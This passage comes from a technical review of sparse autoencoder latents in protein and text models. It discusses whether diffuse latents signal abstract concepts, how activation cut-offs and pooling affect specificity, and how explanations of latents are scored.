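The correlation between steering strength and the share of IGHJ4 was 0.943 for latent 12 and −0.980 for latent 49. These correlations measure how regular the trends are, not how large. Ordered latents also steered two other antibody models towards IGHJ6, with correlations of 0.872 for IgLM and 0.986 for ProGen2-OAS. The study reports no attempt to steer those two models with TopK latents, so the evidence for a contrast between the designs comes only from p-IgGen.

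The study attributes the Ordered latents' wide firing to their abstractness. Its results section does so tentatively, suggesting that one reason for the broader firing "may be the abstraction which enables steerability". Since p-IgGen generates sequences from left to right, a latent that helps to choose the J gene would have to be active before the J region begins, and might not depend on any particular residue. The conclusions state more firmly that Ordered SAEs find "more abstract and higher-level concepts", though their patterns are harder to interpret.

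The plots do not show that latents 12 and 49 are diffuse within a sequence. They pool activations from many antibodies, so a latent that fired at only one residue per antibody would also look scattered if the position varied between antibodies. The plot for latent 49 also includes only antibodies with IGHJ4, but a high value of this latent is evidence against IGHJ4, so the scatter in that plot may be background activity in sequences where the latent's concept is absent.

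If the latents really are diffuse, the cause may be something other than abstraction. The study covered only the first 50 latents, which the training loss pushes to fire often. These early latents are also trained to work with very few others, and Chanin and colleagues found that one latent mixes several concepts in that situation. Such a mixture would fire in many places and be hard to interpret.

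The difference in steering has a simpler explanation too. Steering usually adds the latent's direction at every position. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* notes that this suits latents that are normally active throughout a sequence, because the altered vectors then resemble ones the model already produces. When a TopK latent normally fires at position 119, the model has already mostly determined the J region the latent responds to, so adding its direction earlier may have no useful effect. The study itself suggests that several TopK latents jointly represent the gene, so raising only one does not shift the output.

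A cleaner test would compare diffuse and localised latents from the same autoencoder that match IGHJ4 equally well and fire equally often. If the diffuse latents steered better, the differences in dictionary size, training data and selection could not explain it.

### A coarse latent for hydrophobicity

Steering also works with a latent that is hardly abstract. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained Matryoshka SAEs on the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, which supplies the input to the structure predictor ESMFold. They expected the early groups of latents to capture broad concepts. In one of these SAEs, the first group held about 20 of the 10,240 latents (0.2%).

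One of those latents, f/2, correlated strongly with residue hydrophobicity. Hydrophobicity is general, since every protein has hydrophobic residues, but it is nearly a token-level property, because amino acid type largely determines it. More than a third of the residues in a typical protein are hydrophobic, so a latent for them would fire all along most chains. Scrambling a protein's sequence would change where the latent fires but hardly change the number of residues it fires on.

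Parsan and colleagues pushed f/2 downwards in the last layer while ESMFold predicted the structure of the protein myoglobin. The surface area exposed to water rose by 31.5%, even though ESMFold still received the correct sequence. For comparison, they steered one randomly chosen latent from each of the four groups. Three had no effect and one had a small effect. A latent can therefore have strong and specific effects on the output because it tracks a simple chemical property, so successful steering does not show that the latent's concept is abstract.

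The nested design did not match more annotated concepts either. Matryoshka and TopK autoencoders each matched 233 of 476 concepts in the large ESM-2. In the smallest ESM-2, the Matryoshka autoencoder matched 72 and the TopK autoencoder 95. Parsan and colleagues did not compare how widely latents in the different groups fire, which would be the relevant test here.

Composition could also lie behind the disordered-region latents and the Evo 2 species signal described earlier.

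### Slow and fast signals in text

Work on text models offers better support for a link. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* divides the dictionary into a high-level part, with 20% of the latents, and a low-level part with the rest. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the high-level part must rebuild the vector by itself. A further loss compares its activations $z_t$ at token $t$ with those at the previous token:

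$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(i)})}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(j)})}},$$

where $i$ and $j$ number the pairs of tokens in a training batch and $s$ is the cosine similarity. (The full loss adds a mirror-image term.) The loss is low when a token resembles its neighbour in the same text more than it resembles tokens from other texts. This rewards latents like C, which are steady in some sequences and silent in others. A latent that fired equally on everything would make all the pairs more alike and so gain nothing.

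The loss trains these latents to be diffuse, so their diffuseness is not evidence that they stand for abstract concepts. What they encode is more informative, because training used no topic labels. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* used exam questions to test whether small sets of latents could identify a token's subject area, the question it came from, and its part of speech. The new latents did clearly better than those of ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs on subject and question, and about as well on part of speech. On Gemma 2 2B, they explained 75% of the variance, the same as the Matryoshka SAE.

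Variations on the method, tested on the small text model Pythia-160M, show which kind of information depends on the spread:

| Change to the method | Subject area | Which question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| compare with a random earlier token, not the previous one | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| make half of the latents high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| reward similar neighbours without comparing other texts | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

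The figures are changes in accuracy. Requiring consistency over longer distances made the latents much better at identifying the particular question, but no better at identifying its subject. A wider pattern can therefore identify a particular text more strongly without representing a more general idea. The last row suggests that smoothness alone is not enough, and that much of the effect comes from the contrast with other texts.

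Even the high-level part contains some concepts that are close to the words. Judging by its index, the latent labelled "words related to Colorado or colon" belongs to this part. The label describes a spelling pattern more than a topic, though a language model wrote it and it may be wrong.

The same study spliced unrelated texts together and plotted the most active latents. One splice joined a passage of Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and an English translation of the Bhagavad Gita. The new latents switched on and off near the joins. The top latents of a Matryoshka SAE were diffuse, but they fired across all three passages without distinguishing between the topics. They could still represent something the passages share, such as being written in English.

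### How much of a vector changes slowly?

*Priors in Time* takes a different approach and asks how much of the vector at each token the model could have predicted from earlier ones. Its method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits the vector in two:

$$x_t = x_{p,t} + x_{n,t}.$$

An attention step computes the predictable part $x_{p,t}$ from the earlier tokens, and a sparse code represents the new part $x_{n,t}$. To see what each part captures, the study also divided the original vectors into slow and fast components, with equal energy in each. It then measured similarity on a scale from 0 to 1:

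| Representation | Similarity to slow component | Similarity to fast component |
|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

Ordinary autoencoders therefore capture the fast component better than the slow one, at least in the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B that the study used. If text models store abstract information mainly in slow signals, the latents of these autoencoders may represent it poorly.

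The predictable part makes up roughly three-quarters or more of the reconstruction by size but varies little, explaining only 11–17% of the variance, compared with about 65% for the new part. In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable part was much more similar between tokens of the same event than between tokens of different events. In chat transcripts, it separated the user's words from the assistant's.

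Those results support a link between slow signals and concepts remote from the tokens, but slow signals also include other things. In the chat transcripts, the predictable part also arranged tokens by position in the text. With sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is unexpectedly the verb, it reflected the correct grammar better than ordinary latents did. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* predicts that grammar will appear in the fast, local part, so the division into slow meaning and fast syntax is only approximate.

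The predictable part is also not a set of diffuse latents that each stand for one concept. Its code is not sparse, and the readable latents the study presents come from the new part. The results show that middle layers hold plenty of slowly changing information, but a typical diffuse latent may not represent any single piece of it. For example, Gemma's context-binding latents follow the current topic without standing for any fixed topic.

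### Melting temperature from single residues

A nanobody is a small antibody fragment that works as a single chain. Its melting temperature, the temperature at which it unfolds, is a property of the whole molecule. Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga (2026), in *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, fine-tuned the smallest ESM-2 model to predict this temperature from the average of the model's final vectors. On 147 test sequences, the rank correlation between predicted and measured temperatures was 0.780, compared with 0.695 when they left ESM-2 unchanged and trained only the final predictor.

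They then trained an autoencoder with 10,240 latents on the adapted model, and a linear predictor on the latents' average activations. Its rank correlation was 0.787, so the latents kept the relevant information. Several of the latents with the largest weights fired strongly at a single residue in the nanobodies examined:

| Latent | Main residue | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| 6643 | glutamate 51 | typical nanobody residue where an ordinary antibody's two chains would meet |
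| 8331 | tyrosine 104 | packing at the base of the third loop |
| 6399 | cysteine 23 | bond that holds the fold together |
| 5814 | phenylalanine 44 | packing of the framework |
| 7925 | methionine 41 | filling a pocket in the core |

Simulations of nine mutations gave some support to these roles. The simulated change in stability had the same direction as the latent-based prediction in eight cases, but the sizes agreed less well. Of three neighbouring positions, the simulation favoured methionine at 41, but the predictor gave a larger gain at 42.

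Each of these latents may stand for a local feature that contributes to stability, rather than for melting temperature itself, and the predictor adds up the contributions. So a whole-sequence property need not have a latent of its own. The J gene latents are harder to explain this way, because those at positions 119 and 120 fire on amino acids that every J gene shares.

The nanobody study also has some evidence for the opposite view. Among both the ten latents with the largest positive weights and the ten with the largest negative weights, several had no localised pattern and were hard to interpret. In the unadapted ESM-2, the latents that Murakami and colleagues examined were consistently localised and did not track melting temperature. Training on a whole-sequence label may therefore have created diffuse latents that help predict that label.

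One possible reason is that the predictor averages over all residues, so every position can contribute to the prediction. However, a large change at one residue could shift the average as much as small changes at all of them. To test how much the diffuse latents matter, one could remove them from the predictor and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing localised ones.

### The inference in each direction

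Latents for abstract concepts are not reliably diffuse. The J gene latents are localised, as are most of the family and domain latents in *RumiFold*, and the domain latents in the contact-prediction experiments mattered at very few residues. Latents for concepts of this kind may usually be localised.

A diffuse pattern is some evidence that a latent stands for an abstract concept, if "abstract" means true of the whole sequence. A latent that is steady within sequences and differs between them is a reasonable candidate for such a fact. But even when the association is strong, most diffuse latents can have other explanations. As an invented example, suppose that 500 of a dictionary's 10,000 latents stand for whole-sequence facts, and that half of those 500 are diffuse, compared with 5% of the other 9,500. Then 250 diffuse latents stand for whole-sequence facts and 475 do not. A diffuse pattern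 therefore raises the chance that a latent stands for such a fact from 5% to about 34%, which is a good reason to investigate the latent but not enough to label it. No study of protein models has measured the real proportions.

Spread within a sequence does not measure abstractness in the other two senses. How general a latent is depends on how many different sequences it fires in, and B and C differ ninety-fold in that number despite having the same coverage. Whether a latent's concept is remote from the tokens depends on whether its activation at a residue changes when the surrounding residues change but the residue itself stays the same. The activation of a latent that fires at a single conserved glutamate can depend on context in this way, while that of a latent that fires on hydrophobic residues all along the chain probably would not.

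## Is a diffuse latent simply weaker and less specific?

Calling a diffuse latent "weaker" can mean that its peak activation is lower, that its firing is poorer evidence of its proposed concept, or that it carries less information about some property of interest. Spread implies none of these. For example, the invented latents B and C have the same coverage, but C peaks at 0.9 and B at only 0.05. All the proteins in which C fires are members of the family, compared with at most 1.1% (100 of 9,000) of those in which B fires.

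Information needs a property to be about. If $F$ is whether a protein belongs to the family and $Z$ is whether a latent fires in it, the information that $Z$ gives about $F$ is

$$I(F;Z) = H(F) - H(F \mid Z),$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits. With 100 family members among 10,000 proteins, $H(F)$ is 0.081 bits. Knowing whether C fires removes all of that uncertainty, while knowing whether B fires removes about 0.0015 bits, assuming that B fires in every family member.

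B could be the better latent for identifying a different property. Suppose the 1,000 proteins in which B doesn't fire are exactly the membrane proteins in the dataset. Knowing whether B fires would then remove all 0.469 bits of uncertainty about whether a protein is a membrane protein, even though B's activation never exceeds 0.05. Conversely, a latent that mixes concepts because of a poor fit can activate strongly and still be unspecific.

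Few studies have directly tested whether diffuse activation goes with poor interpretability. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) did so in image models, on the hypothesis that people might find a unit easier to understand if its activation was concentrated in one part of the image. Rank correlations between units' interpretability and the local contrast in their activation maps ranged only from −0.24 to 0.14. These were units of image networks, not SAE latents, but the result doesn't support the idea that a diffuse pattern is usually meaningless.

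### Specificity at different activation levels

The specificity of a latent usually depends on how strongly it fires, so the definition needs a cut-off $t$:

$$\text{specificity}(t) = \frac{\#\{\text{positions with } a > t \text{ where the concept is present}\}}{\#\{\text{positions with } a > t\}}.$$

Machine-learning papers usually call this precision. (In medical testing, "specificity" means the share of healthy people who test negative, which is a different quantity.)

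An early example, from 2023, is a latent for Arabic script in a one-layer text model. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. The Arabic share was 25% among tokens that barely activated the latent and 98% among those with an activation above 5.

A better-known example came in 2024 from Claude 3 Sonnet, a text model from Anthropic. The strongest activations of one latent were almost all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. A language model graded about 1,000 activations for each of four latents, including this one, from 0 (irrelevant to the latent's concept) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations matched consistently, and the grades fell as the activations weakened. All four latents were chosen because they had simple interpretations, so an average latent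 may match its concept less well.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critic objected to naming a latent after the Golden Gate Bridge because, by Anthropic's own grading, the latent is "irrelevant" to the bridge on the median text where it fires. A commenter replied that strong activations affect the model's output more, and suggested measuring specificity by dividing the sum of the activations on the concept by the sum of all activations. For example, if a latent fires at 0.9 on 100 tokens about the bridge and at 0.05 on 900 other tokens, its specificity is 10% by count but 67% (90/135) when weighted by activation.

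Weighting assumes that a latent's effect grows with its activation. Noël's ablations give some reason to doubt this, because activation strength explained very little of the variation in effect among fairly strong activations. The same commenter also warned against ignoring weak activations. If a latent's value combines a signal for the bridge with one for positive sentiment, someone who has studied only the strong activations understands only part of what the latent does.

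Weak activations may be less specific for several reasons. Activation strength may reflect the model's confidence, the latent may respond weakly to related ideas, or the proposed description may be slightly wrong. Another cause is interference between directions that are not quite perpendicular. If an unrelated concept is present at strength 0.5 and its direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the latent's, an encoder that only projects onto the latent's direction will register $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$, the same level as B. If that concept holds along a whole protein, it could produce a pattern just like B's.

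### Do weak activations still mean something?

Later tests found that weak activations are harder to interpret but usually not meaningless. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* used the odd-one-out test described earlier, where random guessing is right 20% of the time. For 56 latents of a small text model, people picked the right example 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time when the activating examples came from the highest tenths of the activation range. Accuracy was lower in the lowest tenths but clearly above chance, and the most interpretable latents stayed above 75% in those tenths too.

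In a variant of the test, all five examples activated the latent, but one came from a different tenth of the activation range from the other four. A language model found a very weak example among very strong ones 51% of the time, compared with about 20% expected if strength made no difference to meaning. When a strong example was placed among weak ones, accuracy never rose above chance. This suggests that strong examples resemble one another closely, while weak ones are too varied for a strong one to stand out.

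*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) provides similar evidence. Explanations based only on the strongest examples were better at ruling out texts that did not activate the latent, but they missed more weak activations.

Weak firing is not always less specific, however. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, plot a latent's peak activation in each news article against the topic a classifier assigns. For a latent that fires on sports statistics, the classifier gives "Sports" a high probability at every activation level. Here a faint activation indicates the predicted topic about as well as a strong one, even if it is weaker evidence that the passage contains statistics.

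Jedryszek and Crook (2026) ran the closest test for proteins in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, using Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. They studied 17 latents that a language model had found coherent in an odd-one-out test, and counted a latent as firing only where it reached 60% of its maximum. A language model then described each latent, and they checked separately whether the description named the right amino acid and the right context, such as a zinc-binding site.

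Seven of the latents were "graded", meaning they fired strongly in some contexts and weakly on many other copies of the same amino acid. The other ten were "context-restricted", firing on at most 18% of the copies of their amino acid even when the cut-off was lowered to 30% of the maximum.

| | Graded | Context-restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 7 | 10 |
| Correlation between activation and amino acid | 0.53 to 0.98 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
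| Descriptions with the right amino acid | 7 of 7 | 10 of 10 |
| Descriptions with the right context, where testable | 2 of 6 | 9 of 10 |

This is some evidence that wide, weak firing goes with lower specificity, at least for contexts. But the graded latents are highly specific to an amino acid, so they are unspecific only if one expects them to detect something narrower. One restricted latent fires on the histidine of the His-Arg-Asp motif found in kinases, but it fired in only nine of the 23 such motifs in the data, so a very specific latent can miss most cases of its concept.

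The sample is small, and Jedryszek and Crook drew it from the less frequent latents after screening out those with an activation density above 0.85. This excluded the most widespread latents, which would be the most useful here.

### How a cut-off changes both spread and specificity

Many of the family-specific latents of Adams and colleagues also fire weakly on most other proteins, so with a low cut-off they can look both diffuse and unspecific.

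Suppose a latent fires at 0.9 on a 20-residue helix in each of the 100 family members, and at 0.05 on 265 other residues in each of them. It also fires at 0.05 on 285 residues in each of 8,900 unrelated proteins.

| Cut-off | Proteins in which it fires | Coverage in those proteins | Specificity for the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 | 95% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 6.7% | 100% |

Specificity here means the share of proteins, not residues. The rows describe the same latent. Under the rules of Adams and colleagues, it would be both a "whole" latent and a family-specific one.

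If a dictionary contains many latents like this, spread and low specificity will be correlated at a cut-off of zero, and much of the correlation will disappear at 0.1. But a cut-off that high also removes all of B's activations, so we can no longer learn anything about membrane proteins from B's inactivity.

### One latent in 80 genomes

The best cut-off can also differ from one sequence to another. Evo 2's prophage latent, f/19746, should fire along a whole prophage, which can be tens of thousands of nucleotides long, so it would look diffuse in any shorter window within it. In the tests by Lindsey and colleagues described earlier, the latent was clean in some bacterial genomes and noisy in others.

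Their score was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses the numbers of true and false positives and negatives:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

The MCC suits this task because prophages are a small part of most genomes. A detector that never fired would be right at most positions, but its MCC would be 0. The latent's mean MCC was 0.636, against 0.680 for the classifier trained on Evo 2's full vectors, which suggests that this one latent holds most of the information the classifier could use.

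Both scores depend on processing. The background level varied between genomes, so an activation that marks a prophage in one genome may be ordinary background in another. Lindsey and colleagues therefore subtracted each genome's mean score and divided by its standard deviation. They then smoothed the result, merged neighbouring regions and discarded short or low-scoring ones. For the classifier, these steps raised the mean MCC from 0.439 to 0.680.

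Lindsey and colleagues suggest two reasons for the uneven performance. Evo 2 may have learned too little about some groups of bacteria, or the latent may carry only part of a prophage signal that the model spreads over several units. Testing whether adding other latents improves the results on the noisy genomes would help distinguish these explanations.

Some of the apparent noise could also be a response to related DNA. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed 305 unannotated regions that at least two model versions had flagged, and classed 47 as other kinds of mobile DNA and 113 as having a weak phage signal. The classifiers selected those regions, so whether f/19746 also fires on them still needs to be checked.

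### Mean and maximum

To predict a property of a whole protein, researchers usually pool each latent's activations into one number. The choice of method can make a diffuse latent look strong or weak. For a protein in which all three invented latents fire:

| Pooling | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over 300 residues | 0.006 | 0.0475 | 0.855 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

Mean pooling makes B about eight times as large as A, while max pooling makes A 18 times as large as B. Neither changes how useful the latents are for identifying the family. B has the same mean in all 9,000 proteins where it fires, so its larger value does not help pick out 100 of them.

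The size can still matter to a predictor trained on the pooled values, because many linear predictors are trained with a penalty on the square of each weight. To move the prediction by 1 using A alone, the weight must be $1/0.006 \approx 167$ with mean pooling but only $1/0.9 \approx 1.1$ with the maximum, so the penalty is 22,500 times larger with the mean. With mean pooling, the predictor will therefore rely much more on C than on A, although the two identify the family equally well. Rescaling each pooled latent to the same variance before training removes this bias.

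The maximum has a different weakness because a single false spike can inflate it. If a latent spikes falsely at one residue in 1,000, independently of the others, about 26% of 300-residue proteins and 63% of 1,000-residue proteins have at least one false spike.

In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) found strong support for using only the highest activations to detect a concept. They used concept vectors, which are directions fitted to a known concept, and scored each token by its dot product with the vector. In COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, detecting concepts from the strongest tokens gave an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.67 from the average over tokens. In a set of texts labelled with emotions, the figures were 0.45 and 0.28. Detection got worse when they included activations below the top 5–10% of those on the concept's tokens.

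Their explanation involves attention heads that respond to a concept and write it back along the same direction. If $s_i$ is the concept's score at token $i$, one such head changes it to

$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the head and the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ favour pairs of tokens with high scores. A token that already scores high therefore gains more than one with a low score, and the gap between them grows. With enough layers the highest-scoring tokens would all receive nearly the same update and become alike again, but real models appear to stop before that point.

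On this account, a few sharp peaks can mark a concept that covers a wide region, so low scores elsewhere in that region do not show that the concept is absent there. In one set of images, only about 40% of the tokens on a concept scored above nearly all the tokens from images without it, even at the best layer.

The mean did much better in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026), where the task was to recover which parts belong to which objects from pooled latents:

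| Pooling | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.897 | 0.889 | 0.893 |
| Maximum | 0.900 | 0.225 | 0.360 |
| Softmax | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.689 |

Softmax pooling is a weighted mean in which stronger activations count more. Taking the maximum was as precise as taking the mean but missed more than three-quarters of the valid links. A pooling method that suits detecting whether a concept occurs anywhere may not suit learning how concepts relate to each other.

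Some tasks hardly need a latent's activation strength. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), text classifiers given only a yes-or-no value for each latent, computed from its summed activation over all tokens, did better than classifiers trained on the model's own vectors.

### Predicting heat stability and location in the cell

Adams and colleagues trained linear predictors, known as probes, on the mean activations of ESM-2's latents. These probes did about as well as probes trained on ESM-2's own vectors, and the latents with the largest weights showed what the probes relied on.

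The thermostability data covered 48,000 proteins from 13 species, and the probes relied mainly on simple amino-acid latents. In layer 24, the latents with the largest positive weights detected arginine, tyrosine and leucine, and those with the largest negative weights detected glutamine, aspartic acid and threonine. In layer 8, the top latent fired mostly on hydrophobic residues.

Mean pooling suits diffuse latents. If a latent fires equally on every glutamine and nowhere else, its mean activation is proportional to the share of glutamine in the protein. Its maximum is the same in every protein that contains glutamine, so max pooling would lose most of the information. A latent that fires in many places and isn't specific to any family can therefore be among the best predictors of a property. Murakami and colleagues also used mean activations, but found several localised latents among their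 top predictors of melting temperature. Their proteins were all nanobodies, which probably differ less in overall composition than proteins from 13 species do.

The results for location in the cell were different. The top latents for proteins in the nucleus fired on nuclear localisation signals, short motifs rich in lysine and arginine that direct a protein there. For proteins outside the cell, one top latent fired at the site where an enzyme cuts off the signal peptide, and two others fired along the peptide itself. Mean pooling diluted these activations over the full chain, but the probe still gave these latents large weights. Evidently, a probe can use a localised latent despite dilution when the motif is informative enough.

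Adams and colleagues list mean pooling as a limitation of their study. Repeating the study with max pooling, and with each pooled latent rescaled to the same variance, would show how much the choice of latents depends on the pooling method. It might also help explain latents that predict well for no known reason, such as one in layer 28 that helps to identify membrane proteins but fires mainly on runs of alanine.

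## How should a diffuse latent be explained, and how should the explanation be scored?

An explanation of a latent has to state which sequences it fires in and where within them it fires. For invented latent A, the second part is harder, because the explanation has to pick out two residues from 300. For C, "everywhere" is nearly right, so the explanation needs little beyond the family name unless the 15 residues where C doesn't fire have something in common.

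A single score for both parts can be misleading. Suppose again that B fires in every family member, and that a researcher turns an explanation into a prediction for each of the 3 million residues in the 10,000 invented proteins and computes the F1 of those predictions.

| Explanation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| fires at every residue of every family member | 0.013 | 0.022 | 0.97 |
| fires at every residue of every protein | 0.0001 | 0.92 | 0.019 |

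The first explanation identifies exactly the right proteins for A but scores close to zero. The second contains no biology, yet it scores 0.92 for B. A high score for a diffuse latent therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a trivial rule.

### What domain-adjusted recall forgives

The tyrosine recombinase latent that Simon and Zou found, f/7653, has the same problem as A. Its precision is 1 but its recall is only 0.011, so

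$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.011}{1 + 0.011} \approx 0.02.$$

With domain-adjusted recall, which counts whole regions as described earlier for the Nudix box, recall and F1 both rise to 1 because the latent fires in all 45 tyrosine recombinases in the test set. This score supports the claim that f/7653 detects the domain, but not any claim about where in the domain it fires, since a latent that fired at two random residues in each domain would also score 1.

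Adjusted recall is also generous to latents that fire widely. If a latent fires at random at a share $p$ of residues, its chance of hitting a domain of $n$ residues at least once is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

For a domain of 180 residues, about the length that f/7653's recall implies, this is 84% when $p$ is 1% and over 99.9% when $p$ is 5%. Adjusted recall therefore does little to rule out false matches to long domains, so ruling them out depends almost entirely on precision. Precision is enough when the domain is rare. But if a label covered 40% of all residues, in long regions, a latent firing at random at 5% of residues would have a precision of 0.4 and a recall near 1. Its F1 would be 0.57, above the 0.5 that Simon and Zou require for a match.

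A diffuse latent can also get a label that is too narrow. Suppose each of C's family members contains one 180-residue domain found in no other protein, and C fires on all of it and on 105 other residues. C's precision for the domain is 180/285 = 0.63, and its F1 is 0.77. C would pass as a domain latent even though it fires along the whole chain. Comparing its activation inside and outside the domain would reveal the mistake.

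### Testing an explanation at each residue

Setlur and colleagues test four kinds of explanation by how well they predict which residues are active:

- Geometry: a classifier uses the 44 descriptors mentioned earlier, computed from the 21 residues around each position. They include how sharply the backbone bends and twists, and some coarse information about amino acids.
- Database label: the residue lies inside a region with a particular InterPro label.
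- Sequence motif: the surrounding residues fit a short pattern that a standard program, MEME, found near the latent's strongest activations.
- Position: the residue satisfies one of the 22 position rules mentioned earlier.

They compare each score with the scores from 100 random shuffles of the active residues within each protein. A latent counts as annotated if its real score is significantly better, after a correction that keeps the expected share of false discoveries below 5%.

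| | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated by any method | 86.5% | 93.5% | 94.6% |
| Geometry | 84.4% | 92.8% | 94.5% |
| Database label, by residue | 42.0% | 61.5% | 67.7% |
| Sequence motif | 69.3% | 77.6% | 77.2% |
| Position | 62.2% | 79.2% | 71.4% |
| Database label, by protein (for comparison) | 56.1% | 56.8% | 56.7% |
| Geometric score below 0.3, among latents annotated by geometry | 95.2% | 81.7% | 91.9% |

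Geometry accounts for most of the coverage, but most of these annotations are weak. Only about 4%, 17% and 8% of all latents in the three layers have a significant geometric score above 0.3 (last row).

A score of 0.2 is still about 20 times what random guessing achieves. Because the score is an average precision, 0.2 means that about one in five of the residues the classifier picks is active, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs. Such a classifier gives a useful hint about a latent but predicts poorly where it fires. Classifiers with better scores can add detail, as with the four ATPase latents that share one database label.

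Setlur and colleagues also checked whether fitting the classifier had inflated the results. When they retrained it for every shuffle in layer 4, the number of significant latents fell by only about 0.3%.

The shuffles may still be too weak a baseline for latents that fire in long runs. Shuffling breaks up the runs, but backbone shape often stays similar over many residues, so a latent unrelated to backbone shape can match it by chance better than its shuffled copies do. A stricter test would shift the latent's whole pattern along the chain by a random distance, wrapping the end round to the start, which keeps the runs almost intact.

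### Why chance is 0.01 for residues and 0.5 for proteins

How well random guessing does depends on how common the active cases are. If a latent is active in a share $q$ of cases and a random rule flags a share $r$, the rule's precision is about $q$ and its recall about $r$, so

$$F_1 \approx \frac{2qr}{q+r}.$$

When $q$ and $r$ are both 1%, as for a typical latent's active residues, this gives 0.01, which is about the chance level of the geometric score.

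The protein-level comparison tests only whether a rule predicts that a latent fires somewhere in a protein. Its median F1 under shuffling was about 0.5, the value the formula gives when the latent fires in half of the sampled proteins and the rule flags half. A database label therefore needs a much higher F1 to reach significance for whole proteins than for residues. Protein-level labels reach significance for about 57% of latents, compared with over 90% for geometry in the later layers, but this does not show that the labels explain the latents less well.

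The 1% figure is lower than the training details imply. An average of 335, 252 and 727 of the 10,240 latents are active at each residue in layers 2, 4 and 6, so the average latent in those layers is active at 3.3%, 2.5% and 7.1% of residues. The 1% may describe a typical latent, with a minority of widespread latents raising the mean. Or it may count only activations above the 80th-percentile cut-off, which would reduce the three means to about 0.7%, 0.5% and 1.4%.

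For a diffuse latent, that cut-off changes what the geometric test measures. Only 57 of 300 residues still count as active for C, so its chance score falls from 0.95 to about 0.19. The test then measures whether backbone shape predicts where C fires most strongly, which may be the only question about location worth asking when a latent fires nearly everywhere.

### Descriptions written by language models

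Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than a fifth of Simon and Zou's latents across the layers. To describe others, Simon and Zou used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, on a random sample of 1,200 latents:

1. For each latent, choose about 40 proteins whose peak activations range from zero to the maximum.
2. Give Claude the database entries for these proteins, each protein's peak activation, and the positions and amino acids at which the latent fires. Ask for a description and a one-sentence summary.
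3. Give Claude the database entries for a separate set of proteins, without activations, and ask it to predict each protein's peak from the description.
4. Correlate the predicted peaks with the real ones.

The median correlation was 0.72. Claude's input for writing the description included the positions where the latent fired, but the test uses only the peak activation in each protein. The descriptions "Fires throughout members of this family" and "fires at two residues in members of this family" would therefore get the same score as each other for A, and likewise for C.

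A correlation of 0.72 is a weaker result than it looks, even as a measure of how well a description predicts which proteins activate a latent. Each set has ten proteins with no activation, ten in the top tenth of the activation range and two in each of the other tenths. A description that separated active proteins from inactive ones, and gave all the active ones the same value, would reach a correlation of about 0.71. The typical description may therefore contain little information about how strongly a latent fires.

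The test also favours latents whose proteins have similar database entries. Latent f/8386 responds to a type of beta helix, a structural motif that occurs in proteins with many different functions and has no Swiss-Prot label. Its description predicted the peaks less well than the descriptions of two other latents that Simon and Zou show, both of which respond to conserved motifs tied to a consistent function. A diffuse family latent like C should score well on this test, because the database entry usually names the family.

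### Three scores from text models

Work on text models offers tests that look inside the sequence. Heap and colleagues describe three of them:

| Score | The language model's task | Problem with a diffuse latent |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | decide which passages contain a token that activates the latent | does not test location |
| Fuzzing | decide whether the marked tokens in a passage are ones that activate the latent | a passage where the latent fires has few inactive tokens to mark |
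| Simulation | predict the activation at every token, scored by correlation | undefined within a sequence where the activation is constant |

Detection would test nearly everything in the explanation of C. It would be of little use for B if the passages were chosen at random, because nine in ten would contain an activating token.

Heap and colleagues relied mainly on fuzzing for the comparison of trained and random models described earlier. For some of the random models, they replaced Pythia's weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, with or without replacing the initial token vectors. For another, they used Pythia's weights from before training.

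Unlike these versions, one control scored near chance. It kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. A good score therefore seems to require that a token have the same vector each time it appears, but not that the model has learned anything. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running a randomised baseline.

Simon and Zou's database labels passed this kind of check, but their written descriptions need it too, especially those of diffuse latents. Attention in a shuffled model still mixes information between residues, so each residue's vector could contain a rough average of the chain's amino acids. An autoencoder might turn that average into a latent that fires along whole proteins. Because protein families differ in composition, a description such as "membrane transporters" could predict that latent's firing fairly well, even though the shuffled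 weights encode nothing about transport.

### A description for every latent

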